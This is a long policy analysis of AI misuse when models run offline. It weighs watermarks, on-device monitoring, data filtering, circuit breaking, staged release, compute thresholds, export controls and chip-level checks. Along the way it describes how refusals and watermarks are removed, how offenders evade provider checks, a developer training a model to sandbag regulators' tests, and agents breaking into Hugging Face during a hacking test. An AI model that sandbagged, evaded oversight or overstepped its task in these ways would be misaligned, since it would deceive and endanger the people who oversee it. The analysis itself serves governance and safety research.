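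**Labels and watermarks** can help a platform recognise AI-made pictures, sound or video. A label is information attached to the file, while a watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. Both depend on the software that makes the file, and the owner of a local model controls that software. The early public code for Stable Diffusion, an open image model, added its watermark in a separate step that users could remove by deleting one line. Many websites also strip labels when they process an upload. In the Takaichi campaign, one Pixiv account marked four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. A provider's records can help rule out its own models, but they can't identify a local one. OpenAI could say only that the cartoons did not appear to come from its models.

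**Ordinary police work** relies on witnesses, seized devices and suspects' mistakes. The criminal with the ten Amazon servers exposed the network address of one of them and left an upload on a public website from inside a victim's system. A seized laptop may hold the model, any modified versions and months of saved conversations, potentially more than the 30 days of records a provider keeps. But police need a suspect before they can seize anything, and encryption may keep them out. With offline use, they would usually start investigating after the harm, whereas a provider sometimes sees the planning.

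### Monitoring on the device itself

A government could try to recreate the provider's monitoring by requiring computers to monitor the models they run. In the software version, a classifier on the device would read each prompt and answer, then block or report dangerous ones. Memory would not be the main obstacle, because a classifier with a billion parameters stored at 4 bits per weight would take up about half a gigabyte of a laptop's 16 GB.

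The operating system could not easily distinguish a language model from other programs that do a lot of arithmetic, so a monitoring classifier would have to sit inside the program that runs the model. Many of those programs are open source, so a user could remove the classifier and rebuild the program. Even with the classifier in place, its reports could go unsent for as long as the device stayed offline.

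A stricter version would use a protected area of the processor to record which software the machine has loaded and sign a statement that outsiders can verify. The computer could then block unapproved models, as games consoles block unapproved games. This would need suitable chips, an operating system that blocks other AI software, and an organisation that keeps a list of approved models. Recognising a banned model would be hard, since changing a single weight changes the file's fingerprint, and quantization changes nearly every weight.

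The technology is still some way from home use. Ansari finds that Nvidia documents such protection for its H100 and B200 data-centre chips, but that none of the four largest providers offers it through its hosted models. A signed statement also matters only if someone requires it. A bank could refuse a connection from a machine without one, but nobody requires one from a computer that runs offline.

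The privacy objection is strong. People may choose a local model so they can discuss an illness, a legal dispute or an employer's secrets without a company reading it. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications, and says it is unsettled whether existing privacy law permits enough of it for enforcement. Errors would add to the intrusion. If 100 million devices each handled ten requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one request in 10,000, it would raise 100,000 false alarms a day, and someone would have to read those private conversations or ignore the alarms.

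In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with the fingerprints of known child-abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service. Within weeks, outside researchers had extracted the matching software and made two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple paused the plan after protests from privacy groups and abandoned it in 2022. The system only had to recognise copies of known pictures, which is far easier than judging whether a question about chemistry is dangerous.

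A compulsory scanner would also create a security risk, since anyone who took control of it could read every prompt on the machine. Criminals already offer fake AI programs that steal users' passwords and keys, according to Anthropic. The Russian group's malware could freeze security updates on victims' computers, and a computer's owner could disable a scanner much more easily.

The rule would also miss the people it was meant to catch, because computers sold before it took effect would keep running models for years and a determined offender could buy one second-hand. Most of the monitoring would fall on law-abiding owners. Ansari therefore turns from monitoring the model to governing the chips it runs on when a machine has no network supervisor.

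### How much misuse has moved offline?

Nobody can count local use directly because it produces no central record. Download totals are a poor substitute, since one person may download a model and never open it, while another shares one file with a whole office. The threat reports offer indirect evidence, much of which suggests that offenders still wanted hosted models in 2026.

Google found state-backed and criminal groups working hard to use hosted models without detection. They used scripts to register accounts, get past text-message identity checks and cancel paid plans before being billed. They also used software that pools several accounts on Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models behind one connection. An earlier Google report describes Xanthorox, a criminal service sold as an independent model that relied on commercial ones with their safeguards bypassed. Even malware that used open models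 could depend on a host. Google identified a Russian government-backed group using a program that sent requests to Hugging Face's online service while running on victims' machines.

Anthropic describes a market in stolen access to AI models. One group sold cheap "Claude" access, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their real Claude credentials to resell. Offenders would have little reason to buy stolen credentials if a free model on their own computer did the same work.

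Evidence is mixed on whether influence operators prefer to run models locally. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that operators in one Chinese province favoured open-weight models run on their own machines, and estimated that the wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff. In June it banned two other groups, probably also from China, that had used ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI did not know why they had chosen an American hosted model over a Chinese one.

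All of this evidence comes from companies examining their own services or attacks they happened to investigate, so it would rarely include an offender who works entirely offline. The reports show that misuse of hosted models was still common, but they don't establish that offline misuse was rare.

If frontier capability froze, influence operators and fraudsters could switch to offline models early, because they need little compute. Groups that run dozens of hacking agents day and night would have to keep renting or stealing compute for longer, so providers and cloud companies would still see some of the most compute-intensive misuse.

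## Can misuse be prevented once anyone can download the model?

Nobody can reliably monitor a model that runs offline, so a developer who wants to prevent misuse has to act before publishing the weights. The developer can change the training data, make the model harder to modify, test it as an attacker would, delay releasing the weights, or withhold them.

### Why hosted safeguards disappear

Providers enforce account bans and screen prompts and answers on their own servers, so these safeguards don't come with downloaded weights. Refusals do, because the developer creates them by adjusting the weights late in training. But this late training changes how the model answers dangerous requests without removing much of what it learned before. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites research that compares the result to a wrapper around intact abilities, which is why a short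 extra round of training can make them accessible again. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents can even weaken the refusals by accident.

Some open-weight models can be misused without being modified. When the British and American testing institutes examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack systems, according to TechInformed. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards of the closed American models they used for comparison, which customers cannot do. Such tests therefore overstate what a criminal customer could get from a closed model, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use its full ability.

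### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Fine-tuning can't bring out knowledge that a model never had. To test whether keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model gives lasting protection, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data. For the others, they first removed documents that might teach something useful for biological weapons.

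A program searched each document for terms from a blocklist and kept any document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the collection. In the strict version, the researchers discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored about half of them. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as the training.

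The researchers measured the effect with exam questions on biology close to weapons research but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard four-option test, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone and added a second test in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second test, and their general knowledge and common sense showed no measurable loss.

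O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing material by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred training steps at most, but the filtered models still resisted the training after 10,000 steps.

The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a few dollars per chip-hour. The researchers acknowledge that compute is not much of an obstacle. They think good training text might be one, because the question set and its documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and a real attacker would need more dangerous material. This obstacle would shrink if an unfiltered open-weight model could write the text.

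The protection failed when the model could read the missing information while it worked. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. They argue that if a search engine can find the information, a person could find it without the model. That is reassuring for single facts, but less so for an agent that reads hundreds of papers and combines them. A laptop can store thousands of papers, so a user could run such an agent offline.

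Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of ability. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models sometimes became easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific facts because they appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, because these need no precise knowledge.

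Hacking appears harder to prevent than biological misuse because much of it is ordinary programming skill. Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro supports this. The company noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during later training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

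Moonshot then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice on the target.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained on everything | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
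| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The figures come from Moonshot's own test and also appear in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Cutting the model's hacking skills removed less than 10 of the 57 points gained since Kimi K3. An attacker could recover some of that loss by trying more often. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, the released version would succeed about 42% of the time per attempt and the full version about 54%, so the released version would need only four or five attempts to do as well as the full one did in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help somewhat less.

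K3.1 Pro's results on AISI's new cyber ranges, described earlier, also suggest that the model was still strong at hacking after the cuts. It did not complete the hardest of these ranges, but they had stronger defences than the older ones.

These cuts also make the model less useful to legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and their strict filter discarded more than 8% of all documents, many of them presumably harmless. A vaccine researcher would get a less knowledgeable assistant, though she could make up for much of this by supplying the papers herself. A security researcher would lose more, because finding a flaw to fix it takes nearly the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Moonshot itself argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

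### Training a model to resist modification

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to make it hard to reach. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal signals when it processes dangerous text and keep them unchanged for harmless text. Another, latent adversarial training, disturbs those signals during training to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model against that behaviour.

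O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, with and without the second method, to their unfiltered model. Circuit breaking resisted clever prompting as well as data filtering did, but it held up much worse against fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with no special biology in it quickly made the protection ineffective. The researchers left out TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, because earlier tests had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

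Filtering and circuit breaking partly complement each other. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using dangerous documents supplied at run time, which filtering alone could not do. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents. The researchers also tried to fill the gap in the model's knowledge with false biology, which Claude wrote by altering real papers. This didn't reliably help and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they could still learn from the false text which answers looked plausible.

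In December 2026, AISI still held that users can remove a released model's safeguards. Making models harder to modify would also have a drawback, because people fine-tune open-weight models for minority languages, medical records or a company's own code. A method that blocked harmful changes but allowed these would need a way to distinguish them built into the weights.

### Testing, staging and withholding

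A developer who can't make a model resist modification can at least test what modification would achieve. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible at hacking challenges and at dangerous biology tasks, giving them a web browser for the biology. The modified copies were still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and the company published the original model's weights.

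Such a test accounts for fine-tuning and search because the testers use both. But the result is only a lower bound on what an attacker could do with the model, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks. Someone may later find a better method or build better tools around the same weights, and by then the developer can't reverse the decision to release them. Puri adds that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on a regulator's tests while keeping its harmful abilities.

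Releasing a model in stages gives outsiders time to test it. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 through its own service and promised the weights by July 27, 2026, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, four days before that deadline. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their tests, and their overall estimate of its ability rested on a single benchmark, ExploitBench. Testers with only hosted access usually can't fine-tune a model as freely as someone who has the weights.

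The interval was also short for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the hosted version in October and promised the weights by November 4, 12 days later. AISI published its results on the new ranges about a month after the weights came out. Staging would help more if developers waited for such results or gave testers the weights privately. Legitimate users would face a delay of weeks.

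Withholding a model's weights prevents outsiders from fine-tuning it for as long as nobody steals them. It also denies access to everyone the developer doesn't select, including small security teams that are never invited. It delays the spread of the model's abilities for only a limited time, since an open-weight model with similar abilities appeared about five months after Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview.

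Moonshot's rule falls between these positions. According to Maier, the company does not want open weights to push the limit of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule restrains Moonshot only while the frontier keeps advancing. Three months after the last advance, it would let Moonshot release the weights of a model only slightly weaker than the best in the world.

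### What distillation does to these measures

An outsider can also distil a new model from a protected model's answers. The new model inherits no circuit breakers, and it learns to refuse only if its training text contains refusals. Withholding the weights doesn't prevent this. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model.

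Developers can also use distillation to protect against misuse. O'Brien and colleagues describe a study in which researchers distilled small models on filtered data and found that fine-tuning did not restore the missing abilities. The models had at most 500 million parameters, and the fine-tuning attacks lasted at most 500 steps.

| Measure | Against fine-tuning | Against documents or search | Against distillation | Cost to legitimate users |
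|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Fails quickly | Little effect | Fails if the student's training text contains no refusals | Some harmless requests refused |
| Filtering biology | Held for 10,000 steps | Fails | Fails if an unfiltered model teaches the student | Less knowledge for medical research |
| Removing hacking material | No published test, but most of the ability remains anyway | Probably fails | Same as for biology | Weaker help in finding and fixing flaws |
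| Circuit breaking | Fails quickly | Helps until combined with fine-tuning | Not inherited | Possible loss of quality |
| Withholding weights | Holds unless someone steals them | Depends on the provider's controls | Only partly holds | No private use, inspection or adaptation |

The entries on distillation, apart from the small-model study, are inferences from how the method works. Nobody has tested each measure against all three attacks on a strong modern model.

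### Laws on use and supply

None of these measures does much against fraud, which needs no dangerous knowledge. As Puri points out, a phone scam script can sound much like an honest sales call, so a filter would struggle to tell them apart. Governments can forbid particular uses and products instead of restricting the capability.

The EU has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nude images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, to prohibit AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban applied from December 2, 2026, including to systems already on the market.

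A supplier breaks the ban by offering a system intended for making such material. A supplier can also break it by offering a general image generator that predictably makes such material without "significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The law expressly lets developers build the capability to generate or alter images. People may lawfully use a badly protected image tool for other purposes, and the rules allow for police work, safety tests and medical images. Legitimate users lose much less than they would if the law banned the underlying models.

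While lawmakers were negotiating, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a European group that studies automated systems, warned that the ban could reach too far into open-source development. It argued that developers who take proper precautions should not be liable when someone else breaks them. The final text partly addresses this concern. After a safeguard fails, the supplier only has to make corrections that are reasonable given how it released the system. The law gives open-source release as one example.

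Who has broken the law will depend largely on whether a short fine-tuning run counts as a significant technical modification. If it does, a developer whose image model produces prohibited images only after fine-tuning has probably complied, and the person who publishes the altered version is breaking the law.

The ban may not cover someone who makes such images at home on a personal device for his own use, because the amended Act's duties for people who use AI systems exclude an individual's purely personal, non-professional activity (marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). National criminal law may still apply.

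Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the law through parliament, described it in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release as "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". It works best against suppliers that authorities can find, such as companies with a website, an app store listing or a payment account. Copies of the original DeepNude still circulate and contribute to sexual extortion, according to Puri. An anonymous copy has no company behind it to fine. The ban would still help if many offenders want a simple app and would not install and modify a model themselves. Fine-tuning and distillation don't weaken the ban, because it concerns what people make and sell.

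### The weakest link

Attackers can choose among all the models that developers have published. Let cᵢ be the ability of released model i at some harmful task. The ability available to an attacker is then:

A = max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

On Moonshot's own hacking test, publishing the full version of K3.1 Pro would have raised A, the best score among models attackers can download, to 90.5%. Moonshot instead published a trimmed version that scored 81%, which left A at 85.7% because DeepSeek's model was already available. Trimming lowered the model's score by 9.5 points but lowered A by only 4.8 points. Even if Moonshot had removed the model's hacking ability entirely, A would still have been 85.7%.

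To hold A below a chosen level, every developer able to exceed that level has to cooperate. In late 2026, a few companies made the strongest open-weight models, and most of them were Chinese and competing with each other. A stall would enlarge this group. Under the earlier estimate for frozen capability, a developer with $10 million could match a billion-dollar training run within about one and a half to three and a half years, and developers with far less money would follow. Any new entrant could release an unfiltered model out of conviction, for publicity or through carelessness.

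A can't fall below the level set by models already released while copies of them survive. AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reports. When the frontier moves fast, old models soon become weak compared with new ones, and defenders have stronger tools. In a stall, the unfiltered models of 2026 would stay close to the best available for years. People could keep compressing them for smaller devices and use them to teach new models what the new models' developers had left out.

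Cooperation is therefore most useful for abilities that no published model yet has. For exploit-writing, it came in 2026, too late to do more than slow further gains. The risk in biology is less clear, because the models of mid-2025 gave beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory and the effect of stronger models is unknown. If the published open-weight models are not yet dangerous in biology, filtering by all the leading developers could keep open-weight models below that level, at least until someone outside the group trains a capable model without filtering.

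## What would be left of compute-based governance?

A government that doubts whether every developer will cooperate can regulate the computing power they all need. Compute-based governance means rules on AI chips and training compute, such as legal thresholds for large training runs, export controls on chips, and checks on data centres. These rules rest on the assumption that dangerous capabilities come from large machines in known places, which would become less true as near-frontier models spread to laptops.

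### Why governments regulate compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Regulators can detect it, because a large training run needs a building full of chips and a lot of electricity. They can restrict access to it by refusing licences to sell advanced chips. They can measure it in FLOP, which gives a rough idea of how capable a model will be.

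Detection is much less effective for a model running at home. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day during training. A gaming PC drawing 600 watts around the clock uses about 14 kilowatt-hours a day, whether it is running a language model or a game.

Licensing works only because few companies make advanced chips. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made chips with features below 14 nanometres. TSMC of Taiwan dominated production of the most advanced chips, and Samsung and Intel were its only rivals.

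Compute is a crude measure of danger, and supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use a threshold to pick out models that deserve a closer look, for example through notification and testing. The test results can then inform the safety measures a developer must take.

### The rules in late 2026

| Instrument | What triggers it | What follows |
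|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | Presumption of systemic risk, notice to the European Commission within two weeks, testing, incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Public report at release, incident reports, and a safety framework if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| US export controls | A chip's speed | Licence needed to sell it to China and some other countries |
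| Location and workload checks on chips | Mostly proposals | Proof of where a chip is or what it is doing |

A developer can try to rebut the EU's presumption by showing that its model is not especially capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or number of users. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure as California. California's choices in implementing its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

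The United States has no federal threshold of this kind. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A bill drafted by Anthropic and circulating in Congress in October 2026 would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

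All the thresholds depend on developers reporting their own figures. Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check them.

### How small models stay below the thresholds

Training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of training data, three times as much as writing a token. Suppose a developer trains a 27-billion-parameter model, small enough for a 16 GB card at 4 bits, on 11 trillion tokens. This is a generous amount, about 20 times the standard recipe. The run would take

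6 × 27 billion × 11 trillion ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is less than a fifth of the EU threshold and less than a fiftieth of California's. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, but the developer would have plenty of room.

Distillation adds very little to a model's training compute. Generating the 4 billion tokens used to train DeepSeek-R1's distilled models took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training a 32-billion-parameter model on them took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data towards a model's total, but the two steps together come to about a ten-thousandth of its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

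New York's legislature anticipated this problem. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. At the price per FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues use, distilling R1 in this way would have cost about $11,000.

Ansari describes research by Pistillo and Villalobos, who found three other ways to stay below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. It can enlarge a model after the first round of training, or let it reason for longer when people use it. Pistillo and Villalobos also note that a company could train a large teacher, never release it, and sell only the student.

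### Kaplan's figures

By December 2026, the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold was missing large models too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed data that AI companies usually keep secret. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). That total includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

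Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. In his view, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss strong models and had already put one serious incident beyond the reach of regulation, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

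The threshold still has some use despite the disclosure. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He guesses that the first Fable model took about three times that amount. If newer methods need only a third as much compute, a developer would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. These are one forum user's estimates, but the threshold's usefulness does depend on how much compute a dangerous capability needs, and nobody has published that figure.

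### Which way should the line move?

Anthropic called SB 53's training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported the bill, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish said the lower threshold might cover more of Anthropic's models than its rivals', because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the change. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argues that the leading models are at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold, and that a threshold of 10²⁵ would burden small developers and help rich ones. Kaplan's figures weaken his first point, since some recent frontier models used less than a tenth of the compute he cites.

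Sacks is right that a fixed threshold catches more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. It also estimates that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, would catch about 15 new models a year. Epoch AI similarly concludes that regulators must either cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

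Raising the compute threshold makes sense while the frontier is advancing, because regulators mainly want to watch the newest models. If capability froze while efficiency improved, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover equally capable models trained with less compute. Tying the threshold to the largest training run would be no better, because big companies would have little reason to attempt larger runs and the threshold would not fall.

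The next table starts from a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It gives the time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough, and the time until one gaming card could do the training by running continuously for a year. The card performs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Until one gaming card is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 9.4 years |
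| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 5.8 years |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 2.5 years |

The fastest rate is the highest published estimate, and it would probably not last for years. Faster cards would shorten the times in the last column, while the extra memory that training needs would lengthen them. Even at the slowest rate, a regulator would have to cut the threshold tenfold about every two years, and each cut would extend the rules to smaller companies and more universities.

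### What a very low line would catch

A regulator could go further and try to limit the compute needed for misuse itself. Puri tested this idea by estimating how much compute five ordinary jobs use. The table converts his estimates to FLOP.

| Job | Compute |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Screening a day's email for phishing in a 1,000-person organisation | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ |
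| Recognising objects during four hours of self-driving | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Training a system that recommends adverts | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ |

Puri concludes that all these jobs take more compute than any harmful campaign he simulated, so a lower threshold would disrupt legitimate users first. His figures don't fully support this. By the rule of two FLOP per parameter for each token written, the email fraud campaign would take between 10¹⁵ and 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than the call centre needs and at least as much as the email screening.

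The practical conclusion still holds, because harmful and harmless jobs overlap so much in the compute they use that no limit could separate them. With the compute used for the protein study, a model with 2 billion parameters could write up to 250 million tokens, enough for about three million social media posts. That is 30 times as many posts as Puri assumed for the largest version of the Brexit campaign. A limit would have to be more than ten million times lower than the EU threshold to catch even the version of the email fraud that uses the most compute.

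### Export controls and distillation

US export controls measure a chip mainly by its arithmetic speed. Under the October 2023 rule, a chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that is not designed or marketed for data centres is exempt if it scores below 4,800. The RTX 5090 scores about 6,700, so exporting it to China requires a licence, while the RTX 5080 scores about 3,600 and is exempt.

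Memory matters more than arithmetic speed for running models at home. None of the MacBook chips in Puri's comparison is under export control, although the largest MacBooks can hold models too large for any gaming card. The controls also don't restrict buyers in countries that can import freely. They were meant to keep large clusters out of rival countries, and smuggling weakens them even there. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on secure AI chips, judge that the 2023 update to the controls covered the relevant chips and that buyers then turned from legal workarounds to smuggling.

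Distillation is a way around the controls that involves no chips. Buying 4 billion output tokens would cost $100,000 at the $25 per million that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

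Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. One US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

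The public evidence fits the second account better. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 through further training of its existing base model, and DeepSeek has published efficient training methods that other companies now use. But outsiders cannot measure how much any of these companies copied, and the accused developers have a reason to understate it.

If capability froze, the dispute would lose much of its importance within a few years, because student models would catch up with their teacher models and there would be little left to copy. Export controls would then affect how many copies of a model a country could run and how quickly it could train a new one if progress resumed, but they would have almost no effect on how capable a model its citizens could use at home.

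### Checks built into chips

Chips could also report on themselves. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance d and the round-trip time t must satisfy

d ≤ 300,000 km/s × t ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer without help from another machine. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

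Cloud companies can already guess what their customers' chips are doing. Software that reads power, network and memory use has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested this software against customers who disguise their work. A customer could also split a run among several providers. Ansari notes that BLOOM's developers could in theory have hidden their training as 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

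Tamper-resistant counters that record the FLOP a chip performs are further from ready. Ansari reports an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A stall could allow time for this, but home computers would meanwhile be catching up.

These checks suit people who need many chips. Aarne and Petrie give an example from the manufacture of secure chips. If inspectors test a random fraction p of finished devices and an attacker has compromised n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

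1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testing a sample of devices would be more likely to catch someone training a frontier model, which takes thousands of chips, than someone running a compressed model at home, which takes one. If inspectors tested one device in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of detecting an attacker who had compromised 1,000 chips, but a 0.1% chance of detecting an attacker who had compromised one.

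Aarne and Petrie would therefore probably exempt consumer graphics cards. They expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice if a company or state bought them in bulk, and they doubt that anyone could ever train a leading model across large numbers of home computers. They accept that criminals could run and fine-tune models on such cards, but think this would rarely pose a serious threat because criminals would be unlikely to obtain the weights of powerful models.

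That last step fails in this scenario because developers publish the weights and one card is enough to run them. Aarne and Petrie consider the possibility that small amounts of compute turn out to be dangerous, but they still advise against restricting new consumer chips because governments could not recall those already sold. One cheap measure they suggest is encouraging manufacturers to lock down more devices the way games consoles are locked, so that fewer can run any program the owner likes.

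### Barnett's argument that the window is closing

Peter Barnett, who also estimated that half of past AI innovations needed little compute, makes the most direct case that governments could lose compute as a means of controlling AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

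The plan Barnett examines would ban training runs above a compute limit. Governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as factories made them, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Countries would let each other verify compliance. People could keep using existing models, which Barnett assumes are not yet catastrophically dangerous.

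The plan targets training because training is much easier to control than inference. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor every cluster able to run it, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

Deleting the model would not reliably solve the problem, because nobody can prove that no copy survives. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which someone could copy over a fast home internet connection in a few hours. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many chips and repeatedly saves the weights. Even if two rival states each deleted a model, neither could verify that the other had deleted every copy.

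Better algorithms could defeat the plan even if no dangerous model existed yet, because governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring smaller clusters. Barnett writes that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. At the rates in the table of falling compute needs, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train would reach that point in about two and a half to nine and a half years. A ban on efficiency research would delay it, but enforcing the ban would mean tracking researchers as well as chips.

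Barnett rates how hard each development would be to undo. The last column of the table is an inference that applies his list to a stall in which capability spreads.

| Development | Barnett's rating | In this scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread too widely to track | Difficult to reverse | Already true of home computers |
| Better algorithms | Almost impossible | Continue by assumption |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | Almost impossible | Does not happen if the stall starts below that level |
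| Someone releases a dangerous model | Almost impossible | More likely each year if the stall starts above it |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult to reverse | Grows, since people can run AI without a provider |
| States refuse verification | Reversible | Little changed |

So the argument depends heavily on the level at which capability stalled. If it stalled below the level of catastrophic danger, people could safely run models at home, and the stall would do most of what Barnett's plan is meant to do, leaving the plan useful only as insurance against a restart. If it stalled above that level, the plan would come too late, because it offers no practical way to deal with a dangerous model that many people already have.

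Nobody knows whether the models of late 2026 are above or below that level. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes systems that could substantially help develop more dangerous ones. METR's finding that AI was probably responsible for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration therefore makes his assumption about existing models harder to defend.

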